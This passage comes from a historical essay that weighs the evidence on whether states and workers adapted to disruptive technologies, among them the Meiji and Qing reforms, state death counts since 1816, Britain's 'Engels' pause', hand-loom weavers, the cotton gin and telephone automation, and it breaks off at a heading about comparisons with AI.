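The war also widened the gap between Japan and China that it is used to demonstrate. China had to pay 230 million taels, including 30 million for the return of the Liaodong peninsula, which Russia, Germany and France forced Japan to give back. *Indemnity Consideration in Japanese Financial Policy After Sino-Japanese War of 1894-95* (Nagaoka, 1981) puts the total Japan received at 364.5 million yen, about three times its annual budget. The money allowed Japan to adopt the gold standard in 1897, while China had to borrow from European lenders to pay the indemnity. Japan had financed the war partly with bonds, so a defeat would have left it with the debt and no indemnity. Japan's later economic growth is therefore not independent evidence that its reforms were better. However, 1914-1918-online's *Wartime and Post-war Economies (Japan)* notes that the gold standard also caused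 difficulties, and that military spending weighed heavily on Japan in the decade before 1914.

### Why the two countries diverged

Individual policymakers across Asia, such as Li Hongzhang in China, wanted to develop their countries, according to a review of Vries's *Averting a Great Divergence*. The older explanation that Japan's leaders wanted to modernise and China's did not overlooks these policymakers, and also the means that leaders need to carry out reform.

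Koyama and colleagues argue that size made the difference. They picture a country as a line with a threat at each end. A government's strength is greatest at its base and declines with distance. Let *A* be the strength needed to stop an invasion near either border, *d* the distance from the middle of the country to that point, and *β* the strength lost per unit of distance. A single government based in the middle needs strength *A* + *βd*, while two regional governments, each based near a border, need only *A* each. The cost of strength rises with its square, so, leaving out fixed costs, the choice is between

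(*A* + *βd*)² for one government and 2*A*² for two

With *A* = 10 and *β* = 1, one government costs 144 and two cost 200 in a small country with *d* = 2, so uniting is cheaper. In a large country with *d* = 6, one government costs 256 and two cost 200, so dividing is cheaper. The same foreign threat can therefore push Japan toward unification and China toward division. Reform also requires officials throughout the country, and two governments that concentrate on the borders leave the interior thinly governed. Countries that are too small cannot afford an adequate defence with one government or two.

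Much of the Chinese record fits this account. In 1874 senior officials argued over whether to defend the coast or the north-western frontier, where Russia was advancing, and for several years the arsenals mainly made ammunition for an army in the north-west. *Asia's Little Divergence* (Sng and Moriguchi 2014) adds that the Qing had long kept taxes low because an emperor could not monitor officials across such a large territory, and higher taxes would have given them more chances to rob people. China therefore met the crisis with a small government and little money.

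The theory explains less about which small countries survive. Siam, now Thailand, kept its independence with roughly half as many people as Korea, which lost its own. China's size was also not a permanent obstacle, since the Communists built a strong central government over most of the same territory in the 1950s. This doesn't refute the theory, because railways and radio had by then reduced the strength a government lost with distance (*β* in the model).

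The Taiping war did similar damage more directly. It ruined some of the richest provinces and forced the court to hand over taxes and troops to the governors who could win it. Japan's civil war of 1868–69 was short, and the winners took over the government. In China, the old court survived and depended on governors it did not trust. The court quietly encouraged conservative scholars to attack them. In 1870 it failed to defend Zeng Guofan, who had led the fight against the Taiping, when critics called him a traitor for appeasing foreigners.

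Popular accounts often blame the Empress Dowager Cixi, who, according to Chiculture, redirected naval funds to refurbish the Summer Palace. Elman considers this only a partial explanation. The palace did not take all of the navy's money, though a shortage of funds did limit the northern fleet. Even if Cixi had spent less on the palace, China would still have had four fleets whose commanders would not help one another.

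Timing helped Japan, whose leaders had watched China lose the Opium War and faced the Western powers when those powers were busier in China. Chance also played a part. In 1874 Japan sent three ships and about 3,600 men to Taiwan, then under Chinese rule. Foreign observers thought China's steamers could deal with the Japanese force, but the official in charge, Shen Baozhen, agreed to a payment, partly because he wrongly believed that Japan had two ironclad warships. The historian David Pong argues that a naval battle then would have won more support in Beijing for coastal defence. Instead the naval budget fell. A battle might have gone badly for China, since its fleet was already divided, but China would have been fighting when its lead over Japan was greatest.

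Weak central finance seems the best-supported cause, because it helps to explain China's separate fleets, underfunded shipyards and thinly governed interior. China's size and the Taiping war both contributed to this weakness, but Japan and China differed in too many ways for a comparison to show how much each mattered.

### Five other states

Governments elsewhere also tried to modernise. In *State Capacity & the Sino-Japanese Divergence*, Pseudoerasmus (2014) lists Ottoman, Egyptian and Iranian examples and concludes that only Japan transformed its institutions and achieved sustained growth.

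Muhammad Ali, who became the Ottoman governor of Egypt in 1805, began industrial and military reforms half a century before Japan. He conscripted peasants, took over the cotton trade, built textile mills and arms factories, and sent students to Europe. His army beat the sultan's in 1832 and again in 1839. This success alarmed Britain and its allies, who drove him out of Syria. A settlement in 1841 limited his army to 18,000 men, which helped end the reforms by depriving his factories of their main customer. His successors borrowed heavily for railways and the Suez Canal. Egypt went bankrupt in 1876, and Britain occupied it in 1882.

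The Ottoman government began its own reforms, the Tanzimat, in 1839. It promised fairer taxes and equality before the law, and built new courts, schools and ministries. But it defaulted on its debts in 1875, and from 1881 an agency run by its creditors collected several of its taxes. The empire had lost most of its European territory by 1913 and did not survive the First World War. However, Mustafa Kemal Atatürk and many of the other officers who founded the Turkish republic had trained in its reformed military schools, so the state that replaced the empire received some of the benefits of Ottoman reform.

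In Siam, King Chulalongkorn replaced local lords with salaried officials and gradually ended slavery and forced labour. He also gave up large territories to France and Britain, which agreed in 1896 to leave the centre of the country alone as a buffer between their colonies. Ethiopia kept its independence with even less industry. Emperor Menelik II bought modern rifles abroad, some from Italy, and defeated an Italian invasion at Adwa in 1896. His state was still largely feudal, and many of its people were slaves. Italy invaded again in 1935 with aircraft and poison gas, conquered the country within a year and held it until 1941.

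Korea opened its ports under Japanese pressure in 1876. Reformers seized power in 1884, but Chinese troops soon drove them out. In 1894, a government under Japanese influence abolished slavery and the old class system. China recognised the "full and complete independence and autonomy" of Korea in its 1895 peace treaty with Japan, reproduced in "The World and Japan" Database's *Treaty of Peace*, but Japan annexed Korea in 1910.

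### How the verdict changes with the date

Each cell in the table gives three outcomes of adaptation in order: state survival, ordinary people's welfare and their political power. "Partly" in the first position means the state was formally independent but foreigners controlled much of its revenue or policy. In the third position, "yes" means most adults could vote the government out, and "partly" means elections placed some limit on the government. A question mark means the evidence is too thin or mixed to judge. Where a state fell, the second and third entries describe its main successor.

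| Country | 1895 | 1914 | 1945 | Today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | yes / yes / partly | yes / yes / partly | no / no / no | yes / yes / yes |
| China | partly / no / no | partly / ? / no | yes / no / no | yes / yes / no |
| Egypt | no / ? / no | no / ? / no | partly / ? / partly | yes / yes / no |
| Ottoman Empire, then Turkey | partly / ? / no | partly / ? / no | yes / ? / no | yes / yes / partly |
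| Siam, now Thailand | yes / ? / no | yes / ? / no | yes / ? / partly | yes / yes / partly |
| Ethiopia | yes / no / no | yes / ? / no | yes / ? / no | yes / partly / no |
| Korea | partly / no / no | no / ? / no | no / no / no | South: yes / yes / yes; North: yes / partly / no |

In 1914 Japan was the obvious success, but at the end of 1945 American troops occupied it, its cities were in ruins and many of its people were hungry. China had suffered terribly too, but it was among the victors and about to take a permanent seat on the United Nations Security Council. Korea had been perhaps the clearest failure of the seven, but its southern half is now one of the richest democracies in the world.

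On state survival, three of the seven countries pass in 1895 and in 1914, four in 1945 and all seven today. A historian who looked only at the last column would see a perfect record, which partly reflects the choice to count countries instead of governments. The Qing, the Ottomans, Muhammad Ali's dynasty and the Korean and Ethiopian monarchies have all fallen. The record also reflects the choice of cases, because each of the seven still exists under the same name or has an obvious successor. The sultanate of Sulu, in what is now the southern Philippines, is no longer a state and has no obvious successor, and it rarely appears on such lists. Political power has the worst record. No country has a "yes" before the last column, where only Japan and South Korea have one.

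The right end date depends on the question. The last column is encouraging about whether countries can recover within a century and a half. But a Korean born in 1876 would have been 69 when Japanese rule ended, so the earlier columns are a better guide to what people living through a transition can expect.

### Did the states that had to adapt do so?

All seven governments faced serious threats and had reformers who recognised them. Necessity seems to have led fairly reliably to attempts at adaptation, but not to success. By 1914 only Japan had both kept its independence and industrialised on a large scale. Siam survived partly because Britain and France were rivals, and Ethiopia survived largely because of imported rifles and one victory.

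China is a poor example for anyone who argues that the other states did not feel enough pressure until it was too late. After its defeat in 1895 and a foreign invasion in 1900, the Qing court finally adopted reforms like Japan's, including provincial assemblies. In 1911 those assemblies took advantage of a mutiny to declare independence, and the dynasty fell within months. The court had tried to adapt under real pressure, but its reforms helped to bring it down. If a state counts as having felt enough pressure only when it succeeded, the argument is true by definition and cannot be used to predict which states will adapt.

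Laplace's rule also requires independent cases, and these were not independent. Because Japan succeeded, China had to pay it an indemnity and cede Taiwan, and Korea lost its independence. When a technology mainly gives states power over their rivals, they cannot all benefit from it. The recoveries in the table also often depended on outsiders. Korea regained its freedom because other countries defeated Japan, and Ethiopia because British and Ethiopian forces drove out the Italians. A country that lost control to a rival with better AI might get similar help, but there would be no outsiders to provide it if every country lost control at once.

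## States and societies that did not survive

All seven countries in that comparison still exist, which makes them unusual. The sociologist Charles Tilly estimated in 1975 that Europe had about 500 more or less independent political units in 1500 and about 25 in 1900. At most one in twenty survived, and the actual share is lower because several of the 25, such as Belgium and Italy, were new.

### Gunpowder and Europe's small states

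Many scholars attribute this decline to military technology. Siege artillery made old walls useless, new fortresses were expensive, and armies kept growing. Only large states could afford to defend themselves, and they absorbed the rest. If this is right, gunpowder is a bad precedent for the argument from past adaptation, because most of the states that faced it failed to adapt.

Abramson (2016), in *The Economic Origins of the Territorial State*, tested the explanation using the borders of European states between 1100 and 1790, including small principalities and city-states missing from digital atlases. The median state shrank from about 15,000 square kilometres in 1100 to about 290 in 1790, smaller than Malta. The average state more than doubled in size between 1400 and 1790, from about 33,000 to 71,000 square kilometres, but a few very large states account for that increase.

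Abramson also estimated how size affected a state's risk of dying. Leaving out the terms for particular states and periods, the model is

risk at age *t* = λ₀(*t*) × exp(δ × ln(size))

Here λ₀(*t*) is a baseline risk that depends only on the state's age. The estimate of δ is positive, which means that large states died more often than small ones; it would be negative if size protected states. The estimate did not change measurably in the centuries when cannon and muskets spread. Abramson's explanation is that rulers before the French Revolution could hire their soldiers, and trading cities had the money to do it. Venice's revenue in the fifteenth century was 60% higher than France's.

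Most of the small states seem to have disappeared after 1790. Under pressure from Napoleon, the Holy Roman Empire abolished about a hundred of its member states in 1803, and the unifications of Italy and Germany absorbed most of the others by 1871. Railways helped Prussia win the wars that unified Germany, but so did nationalism and skilful diplomacy, and it is hard to say how many small states would have lasted without railways.

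### How the list of states changes the death rate

Proper lists exist for the period since 1816. In *State Death* (2007), the political scientist Tanisha Fazal counts a state as dead when it formally loses control of its foreign policy to another state. Of 207 states that existed at some time between 1816 and 2000, 66 died, about 50 of them by force. Buffer states, which lie between two rivals, were most at risk, and power did surprisingly little to protect a state.

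A third of the 207 states on this list died, but half of the countries that existed in 1816 are gone. The figures differ because many of the 207 are former colonies that became independent after 1945, and violent state death has virtually ceased since then, as Fazal (2004) found in *State Death in the International System*. The figure of one half is better for judging how states coped with nineteenth-century weapons and ships, because states founded after 1945 never had to face a nineteenth-century empire.

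Even half is too low an estimate of the share of states that died, because the count leaves some states out. Researchers usually start from the Correlates of War Project's *State System Membership (v2024)*, which until 1919 includes a state only if it had at least 500,000 people and both Britain and France had sent it diplomats. If Britain annexed a kingdom before sending an envoy, the kingdom was never on the list, so its disappearance does not count as a death.

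Fazal noticed the problem and, as *State Membership in the International System* explains, also included states that had signed a treaty of alliance, commerce or navigation with Britain or France. Griffiths and Butcher (2013), in *Introducing the International System(s) Dataset (ISD), 1816–2011*, dropped the requirement of relations with those two countries and lowered the population threshold. They lowered the threshold again in a second version, whose codebook (Butcher and Griffiths, 2020) requires a population of at least 10,000, autonomy, and sovereignty that is either uncontested or acknowledged by the relevant foreign powers.

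| List | Smallest population | States counted | No longer independent, or died at some point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fazal | 500,000 | 207 | 66 (32%) |
| Griffiths and Butcher, first version | 100,000 | 363 | about 170 (46%) |
| Butcher and Griffiths, second version | 10,000 | 482 | about 290 (60%) |

The last two figures in the right-hand column are approximate and come from subtracting the about 195 states that exist today. They rise because nearly all the extra states no longer exist. The second version added 120 states, all of which had ended by 1944.

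The choice of list can reverse the nineteenth-century trend in the number of states. The Correlates of War list has 23 states in 1820, all in Europe and the Americas, while Butcher and Griffiths's list has about 219, according to *Before Colonization*, the Asian Review of Books' review of their 2025 book. The number of states grows through the nineteenth century on the Correlates of War list but collapses on theirs, and the two counts converge around the First World War. Griffiths (2025), in *Colonization*, calls the collapse perhaps the largest extinction of states in history.

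A wider list is not necessarily better. Nine of the 120 additions are German states that ended on 18 August 1866, the date of a treaty of alliance with Prussia. Four Māori entries end on 28 October 1835, when northern chiefs signed a declaration of independence for New Zealand. A state called New Zealand begins that year and lasts until Britain annexed it in 1840. The dataset treats all of these as states that ended, but neither the 1866 date nor the 1835 date marks a catastrophe. The additions also include Tonga and Fiji, which are both independent today.

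Any list of states also omits people who had none. The Becker Friedman Institute's *Africa as a Success Story* (2026) reports an estimate of about 45,000 separate polities in Africa in 1880, of which at most 2%, or 900, were state-like. More than half of all Africans lived in polities that were not. The number of states also depends on the definition. Wilfahrt's *A Precolonial Paradox* (2025) finds 248 African states in the nineteenth century by requiring a durable elite class, regular extraction of wealth and a territorial administration. Nobody can calculate what share of the polities outside such counts disappeared.

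### Collapse and ageing

Nearly all of these states ended because another state took them over. Archaeologists use "collapse" for a different ending, in which the government, the cities and much of the trade disappear and no other power replaces them.

The best-known general theory is Joseph Tainter's, in *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988). Tainter argues that societies solve problems by becoming more complex. They add officials, soldiers, canals and laws, which all take resources to maintain. Since people try the least demanding solutions first, each addition tends to bring less benefit than the last. Suppose that *C* units of complexity bring benefits of 10√*C* and take *C* in resources to maintain. A society with 25 units has a surplus of 50 − 25 = 25. If new problems push it to 64 units, its benefits rise to 80 but its surplus falls to 16. A drought that destroys 20 would now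 ruin it, though it would have survived the same drought at 25 units.

Tainter thought a new source of energy could delay this point, as coal did for industrial countries. That view supports the optimists. He also argued that a modern state cannot collapse alone, because its neighbours would either absorb it or prop it up. This helps explain why the lists since 1816 contain so many conquests and so few collapses. For the same reason, the lists are poor evidence about a crisis that hits every country at once.

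The theory is hard to test because nobody has a good measure of the return on complexity. In *The vulnerability of aging states* (2023), Marten Scheffer and colleagues studied a simpler question, whether a state's risk of ending depends on its age. Using data on hundreds of premodern states, they found that the risk rose steeply over roughly the first two centuries and then levelled off.

Scheffer and colleagues found that states became more fragile with age, which bears on the hope that today's societies are robust because they have survived so much. If time mainly weeded out fragile states, the survivors would get safer with age, as in the mixed population described earlier. If weeding out did occur, then, something else outweighed it. Scheffer and colleagues suggest environmental damage, growing inequality and rulers who take too much, but they cannot tell from their data which was responsible.

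Part of the result could be survivorship bias. A state that lasted only five years leaves few inscriptions and may never enter a database, which would make young states look safer than they were. A state's age also doesn't measure its experience of new technology, since most premodern states went two centuries without anything like the steam engine.

### When collapse helped ordinary people

Luke Kemp, one of Scheffer's co-authors, thinks historians have mourned the collapse of societies that their subjects were often better off without. In *Goliath's Curse* (2025), he calls a society a "Goliath" if a few people dominate the rest by force, usually by controlling something easy to seize, such as stored grain. He argues that inequality makes Goliaths fragile. After a collapse, their subjects no longer had to pay taxes or serve in the army, and skeletons from western Europe suggest that people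 grew taller after the Roman Empire fell.

Height is useful evidence because it reflects diet and disease in childhood. But adult skeletons come from people who lived long enough to grow up, and those who died in the invasions and famines are easy to miss. If the population fell, the survivors would also have had more land each. Other evidence from the same period suggests that living conditions got worse. In post-Roman Britain, ordinary households lost access to good pottery and tiled roofs, and cattle became smaller.

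Kemp's claim therefore seems plausible for some people in some collapses. It is another reason not to treat a state's survival as proof that its people did well, but it gives little reason to expect people to do well in a future collapse. Medieval peasants could feed themselves when their government disappeared, whereas most people today depend on supply chains, and Kemp himself expects a modern collapse to be far worse.

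### Peoples who outlived their states

*Questioning Collapse* (2010), a collection edited by the archaeologists Patricia McAnany and Norman Yoffee, makes a different criticism. It was largely a response to Jared Diamond's bestseller *Collapse*, which explained the end of several societies partly by the damage they had done to their environments. Many contributors reply that the people of these societies did not vanish. The Maya left many of their great southern cities in the ninth century, but Maya states flourished further north for centuries, and millions of people still speak Mayan languages.

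In Diamond's account of Easter Island, the islanders cut down their trees, ran short of food and fought one another. The archaeologists Terry Hunt and Carl Lipo argue that rats did much of the damage to the forest and that the population did not crash until Europeans arrived. In 1862 and 1863, slave raiders from Peru carried off around 1,500 islanders. A few returned and brought smallpox, and by 1877 only about 110 people were left. If Hunt and Lipo are right, the usual story blames the islanders for a collapse that outsiders caused.

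Political institutions can also persist after a state has formally ceased to exist. Griffiths points out that colonial governments sometimes ruled through the institutions of the states they had absorbed.

Not all of this counts as successful adaptation. Today's Maya descend from the survivors, so their existence doesn't show how many others died when the cities emptied. A king who kept his palace under a British governor kept very little of his power. McAnany and Yoffee give good reason to record what happened to the people separately from what happened to the state, but doing so will sometimes make the record of adaptation look worse.

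### How many deaths technology caused

Butcher and Griffiths classify how each state ended, using categories such as colonisation, conquest, unification and partition. They have no category for technology, so their list can't be used to count the states that ended because of it. Attributing a state's end to a technology requires some reason to think the state would have survived without it.

The Mahdist state in Sudan comes close to meeting this standard. In 1885 its army captured Khartoum from an Egyptian garrison under a British general. The British returned in 1898 with machine guns and armoured gunboats, after building a railway across the desert. At Omdurman they killed more than 10,000 Sudanese in a morning and lost about 50 of their own men. The enemies were the same as in 1885, and the main change was in British transport and weapons.

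In most cases, it is harder to tell how much technology mattered. The Spaniards who destroyed the Aztec Empire had steel, horses and cannon, but local allies made up most of their army, and smallpox killed much of the population they were attacking. Russia, Prussia and Austria divided up Poland in the eighteenth century with weapons that the Poles also had. Most of the German princes who joined Prussia in 1866 did so by treaty.

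The evidence is stronger for colonial conquest as a whole than for any one conquered state. Europeans had traded along the African coast for four centuries while controlling little of the interior. Within a few decades of getting quinine against malaria, river steamers and fast-firing rifles, they took nearly all of it. Of the 120 states that Butcher and Griffiths added, nearly half ended between 1880 and 1911. Rivalry among the European powers also drove the rush for territory, but the same rivalry had not caused a similar rush in 1780.

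Some states on the list fell to non-European conquerors. The armies of Menelik II conquered three small kingdoms, Gera, Gomma and Gumma, and his imported rifles also kept Ethiopia independent. Someone who counts Ethiopia as a successful adaptation but has never heard of these kingdoms will leave out three states that did not survive.

A cautious historian could probably attribute the fall of only a handful of states to technology with confidence, mostly in the colonial conquests of the 1890s. Technology likely played the same role in several dozen more cases. In almost all of these cases, the state fell to a rival that had the technology, and hardly any states seem to have fallen because of a technology their own people had adopted. Counting the states that disappeared therefore lowers the estimated odds of survival much more for a country that falls behind a hostile power than for one whose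 own firms and offices adopt something new.

The second kind of failure would leave fewer traces, since it involves no invasion. Wilfahrt describes something like it in Ngoyo, a kingdom on the Atlantic coast of central Africa. As overseas trade became more lucrative, it created sources of power that the king could no longer control directly, and the kingdom collapsed.

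## People who lost while their societies adapted

Britain is the usual example of successful adaptation to machinery, and by 1900 its workers were much better off than their great-grandparents. But national averages do not show what happened to particular groups during the transition, or whether the people who lost were the ones who eventually gained.

### British wages, 1780 to 1840

In 1845 Friedrich Engels described English workers living in misery while industrialists grew rich. Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, thinks Engels was largely right about the preceding decades. Allen estimates that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages (wages adjusted for prices) rose by only 12%. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%.

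Allen explains both periods with one model. New machines made capital more profitable, and the rate of profit rose from about 10% a year in the late eighteenth century to over 20% by the middle of the nineteenth. Employers could not easily use labour in place of capital, so the owners of capital took a larger share of income. They also did most of the saving, and as they reinvested their profits, the supply of capital caught up and wages began to rise along with output. When Allen runs the model without population growth, the pause disappears, because the economy no longer has to equip so many extra workers.

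Other historians dispute the wage figures. Allen relies on Charles Feinstein's series, while Gregory Clark's rises much faster. Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf made a third from the pay of workers hired by the year instead of by the day. *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts 2020) gives the totals.

| Series | Rise in real wages, 1780–1840 |
|---|---|
| Feinstein | 12% |
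| Feinstein's wages with Allen's price index | 18% |
| Humphries and Weisdorf | 35% |
| Clark | 46.5% |

Output per worker rose by about 38% over the same period on the newer estimates that Crafts uses, so if Clark is right, real wages grew faster than output per worker. Clark and Feinstein differ mainly over prices. Allen accepts some of Clark's price data but considers other parts worse than Feinstein's, and finds that an index combining the best of both is much closer to Feinstein's. Even in Clark's series, wages stop rising for a time, though the pause is less dramatic.

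Crafts prefers Allen's wage series to Clark's but rejects his conclusion that labour's share of national income fell. A worker's standard of living depends on the price of what the worker buys, whereas labour's share depends on the price of what workers produce. British workers produced a great deal of cotton cloth, which was getting cheaper quickly. Measured against the price of British output, wages rose by 34% between 1800 and 1840, while output per worker rose by 26%. Starting from a labour share of 55.8% in 1800, Crafts gets

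55.8% × 1.342/1.265 = 59.2%

for 1840, where Allen had 49%. On these figures profits grew at the expense of landlords, so the main redistribution was from the old rich to the new rich.

Crafts also points out that Britain's population was growing much faster than before. Going by earlier experience, this growth should have reduced real wages by about 25% by 1820, so even a small rise was a good result. That is a fair defence of industrialisation as a whole, but two generations of workers still gained little from it. Wages also don't measure everything that happened to them. In 1841, life expectancy at birth was about 26 years in Liverpool and 45 in rural Surrey.

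Few of these workers had any say in the matter. Parliament banned trade unions from 1799 to 1824, and even after the Reform Act of 1832, no women and only about one in five men could vote.

### Hand-loom weavers

Machines at first made hand-loom weavers richer. Mechanical spinning made yarn cheap, which increased demand for weavers, and their earnings rose from 75 pence a week in 1770 to 276 in 1805. Their numbers grew from 37,000 in 1780 to 240,000 in 1820. But by 1830, according to the figures Crafts collects, earnings had fallen back to 75 pence, which bought less than it had in 1770. Only 43,000 weavers remained in 1850. *A New Industrial Revolution?* (Kishtainy 2025) recounts Engels's description of weavers in Manchester working 18-hour days to survive as power looms took over one kind of cloth after another.

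Handloom weavers' earnings had already fallen a long way by 1820, when Britain had only about 14,000 power looms, so the power loom was not the only cause. Plain weaving was easy to learn, and high wages had attracted far too many people to the trade. The power loom then kept earnings from recovering.

The weavers made up about 4% of the British workforce in 1820, too few to affect average national earnings much. If 4% of workers lose three quarters of their earnings and everyone else gains 12%, average earnings still rise by more than 8%.

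Nobody has traced what happened to most of the weavers. Some found better work, many of their children went into factories, and others stayed at the loom until they died. The average wage for 1850 covers only people who were working that year, so weavers who had already died poor no longer lowered it. Survivorship bias can therefore affect the data within a country that survived, as well as the selection of countries to compare.

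The weavers petitioned Parliament for a minimum wage, but the House of Commons refused in 1808, and a similar proposal failed in the 1830s. Most worked at home and had no vote, and employers could easily replace them, so the weavers had little bargaining power.

### Indian textiles

Weavers in British-ruled India also had to compete with British machines. India was a major exporter of textiles in the early eighteenth century, but by the middle of the nineteenth it had lost its whole export market and much of its home market, mostly to Britain.

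In *Deindustrialization in 18th and 19th century India*, Clingingsmith and Williamson (2008) find that conditions in India contributed to the decline of its textile industry from as early as 1700. As the Mughal Empire broke up and droughts became more frequent, grain became more expensive. Weavers spent much of their pay on grain, so their wages had to rise, and Indian cloth lost part of its price advantage. Clingingsmith and Williamson attribute most of the decline before about 1810 to these conditions, and the later decline mainly to the falling price of British factory cloth.

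Estimates of total income also suggest that British machines were only part of the cause of India's economic decline. In *India and the great divergence*, Broadberry, Custodis and Gupta find that Indian income per person fell throughout the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, then stabilised in the nineteenth, when most of the factory cloth arrived. Relative to British income, it fell from over 60% in 1600 to under 15% by 1871. But they also find that India's total industrial output fell slightly in the first three decades of the nineteenth century, so industry shrank outright rather than just growing more slowly than farming.

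Average income can stay stable while people who live by spinning and weaving are ruined. Lower cloth prices helped Indians who bought cloth but hurt Indian spinners and weavers. Neither group had a vote in the British Parliament, which set terms of trade under which Indian cloth was taxed heavily in Britain while British cloth entered India at low duties. The East India Company, which ruled Bengal, had also used its power to make weavers sell to it at low prices. Accounts of how Britain adapted to the power loom usually leave these people out because they lived in another country, although the same government ruled them.

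### Slavery after the cotton gin

The raw cotton for British mills came mainly from the American South. Most of the South could grow only short-staple cotton, whose seeds stick to the fibre, and a person might clean a pound a day by hand. Eli Whitney's cotton gin, invented in 1793, could clean about fifty pounds a day. American cotton production rose from a few thousand bales in 1790 to about four million in 1860, and the number of enslaved people rose from 700,000 to nearly four million. Slave traders and migrating planters moved about a million people from the older slave states to the cotton frontier, often separating them from their families.

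Without the cotton gin, which made cotton cheap to clean, planters would have had much less reason to expand slavery across the Deep South. The expansion also depended on British customers and on land that the United States had taken from Native American nations.

The cotton gin made enslaved workers more valuable to their owners but worsened their lives. They had no vote, and the Constitution counted three fifths of them when allocating seats in the House, which gave their owners' states more power. They gained leverage during the Civil War, when hundreds of thousands fled to the Union side and nearly 180,000 Black soldiers served in its army. The war ended slavery in 1865, 72 years after Whitney built the gin, so few of the people who were enslaved adults at the time he built it lived to be freed by the war.

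### The Plains nations

Some Native American nations of the Great Plains had considerable leverage in the 1860s because they could fight. After a war with the Lakota and their allies, the United States abandoned three forts in 1868 and signed a treaty recognising a large Lakota reservation. Within a few years, railways weakened this position by bringing in troops and settlers and by carrying bison hides to tanneries that had just learned to make them into industrial leather. Millions of bison still lived on the plains in 1870, but fewer than a thousand were left by the late 1880s, and the nations lost their main source of food.

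*The Slaughter of the Bison and Reversal of Fortunes on the Great Plains* (2024), by the economists Donna Feir, Rob Gillezeau and Maggie Jones, compares Native American nations that had relied on bison with nations that had not. People in the bison nations had been among the tallest in the world, but this advantage disappeared entirely among those born after the slaughter. By the early twentieth century, child mortality was 16 percentage points higher in the bison nations than in the others. Income per person in the bison nations is still about 25% lower on average.

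The Native Americans of the plains are the clearest case here of a group that did not recover. Railways were only one cause of their losses, alongside disease, demand for leather and the government's decision to take the land. Many Native Americans were not citizens until 1924, and some states kept them from voting for decades afterwards. Americans who consider the railways a success tend to count the wheat settlers grew on the plains, but not what the previous inhabitants lost.

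### Telephone operators

The best evidence on what happens to individual workers comes from the United States between 1920 and 1940. Telephone operators, almost all of them young women, connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. AT&T then replaced many of them with mechanical switches, which let callers dial for themselves. It made the change one city at a time, and *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross 2024) uses these differences in timing. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in 1924, and Lowell, a similar town ten miles away, switched in 1939.

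Feigenbaum and Gross compared 261 smaller cities that switched to dial telephone service by 1940 with more than 2,500 that did not. In the cities that switched, the number of young women working as telephone operators fell by 50% to 80% almost immediately. These jobs had made up about 2% of young women's employment, but turnover was so high that a much larger share would have held one at some point.

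Young women who reached working age after the switch were no less likely to have a job. More of them became secretaries or worked in restaurants, and Feigenbaum and Gross find no sign that wages fell. Most of the new secretarial jobs were in industries that had not employed secretaries in that city before. The adjustment was weaker in manufacturing cities and during the Great Depression.

The researchers followed women who were already operators from one census to the next, which is difficult because most women changed their names when they married. They used family trees that descendants had put online, and compared each operator with similar working women from her neighbourhood. Operators over 25 were about 7 percentage points less likely to be working ten years later than they would have been without the switch. Of all the operators who still worked, about one in ten had moved to a lower-paying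 occupation because of the switch. The study uses the typical pay of each occupation, so it misses women who stayed in the same kind of job for less money.

The operators had more leverage than the weavers. Operators in New England won a strike in 1919, and American women won the vote nationally in 1920. But company unions replaced the operators' independent unions in the early 1920s, and AT&T was almost the only employer for their skill. Up to 40% of operators left each year, so AT&T could shrink its workforce with little resistance.

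These cities adapted quickly for new workers, but women who had made a career of the job lost out. Someone who looked only at employment rates would see the quick adaptation and miss these women's losses. Their losses were much smaller than the weavers', probably because other employers wanted the same kind of worker.

### Did workers need power to share the gains?

In *Power and Progress* (2023), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue that new technology does not automatically make most people richer. They say most people gain only when employers need more workers, for example because the technology creates new tasks, and workers have enough power to claim a share. Better mills and farming methods in medieval Europe mostly enriched lords and the Church. In their account, British workers began to share the gains from industrialization once railways and new industries created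 jobs and once unions, factory laws and a wider vote gave them more power.

The part about new tasks draws on Acemoglu's work with Pascual Restrepo, which Kishtainy summarises. Automation displaces workers from old tasks, and new tasks "reinstate" them. Displacement dominated early in the Industrial Revolution, but reinstatement became much stronger from the second half of the nineteenth century.

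Acemoglu and Johnson's claim about workers' power fits the dates less well. British real wages were growing by the 1840s, but most working men in the towns got the vote only in 1867, and unions had little legal protection until the 1870s. In Allen's model, investment alone produces the turning point in wages, with no change in workers' power. Acemoglu and Johnson can answer that unions had been legal since 1824 and that governments feared unrest. They may be right, but informal power is hard to date, so their claim is hard to test. Their case is stronger for factory safety, clean water and schools, which higher wages alone did not provide and which governments expanded as more people gained the vote.

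Many economists reply that the long-run gains far exceed the losses, whoever held power. Income per person in Britain is more than ten times what it was in 1800, and Deirdre McCloskey, who calls this rise the Great Enrichment, stresses how much the poorest gained. William Nordhaus estimated that American innovators kept only about 2% of the value of technological advances between 1948 and 2001, with most of the rest going to consumers. This is good evidence that inventors cannot easily keep the benefits, but it comes from a period when nearly all adults could vote and unions were often strong, so it doesn't show what would have happened without those conditions.

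The size of the long-run gain does not answer the complaint about the people who lost, because a weaver who was born in 1785 and died in 1845 gained nothing from the higher wages of 1900.

### Gains that could have compensated the losers

Economists often judge a change by a test that Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed in 1939. A change passes if the winners gain enough to compensate the losers fully and still come out ahead, whether or not they actually pay. For example, if power looms saved buyers of cloth £10 million a year and cost weavers £4 million, the looms would pass even if the buyers gave the weavers nothing.

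Most of the technologies described here would probably pass, except the cotton gin, because it is hard to imagine a sum that would compensate people for being enslaved. Hardly any of the losers received compensation. When Parliament abolished slavery in most of the British Empire in 1833, it set aside £20 million for the owners and nothing for the enslaved. The US government took the Black Hills from the Sioux, who include the Lakota, in 1877. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld an award to the Sioux of over $100 million, which they refused because they wanted the land.

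Dockworkers on the American West Coast did better. In 1960 their union agreed to let employers mechanise the ports, which cleared the way for shipping containers. In return, the employers paid about $5 million a year into a fund for early retirement and guaranteed pay. The union could have closed every port on the coast, so the employers had a reason to share the savings. Casual workers outside the union got much less.

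The Kaldor–Hicks test is useful for deciding whether a technology is worth having, but estimating how often ordinary people's welfare recovered requires knowing whether the losers received compensation or found equally good work.

### The closest comparison for AI

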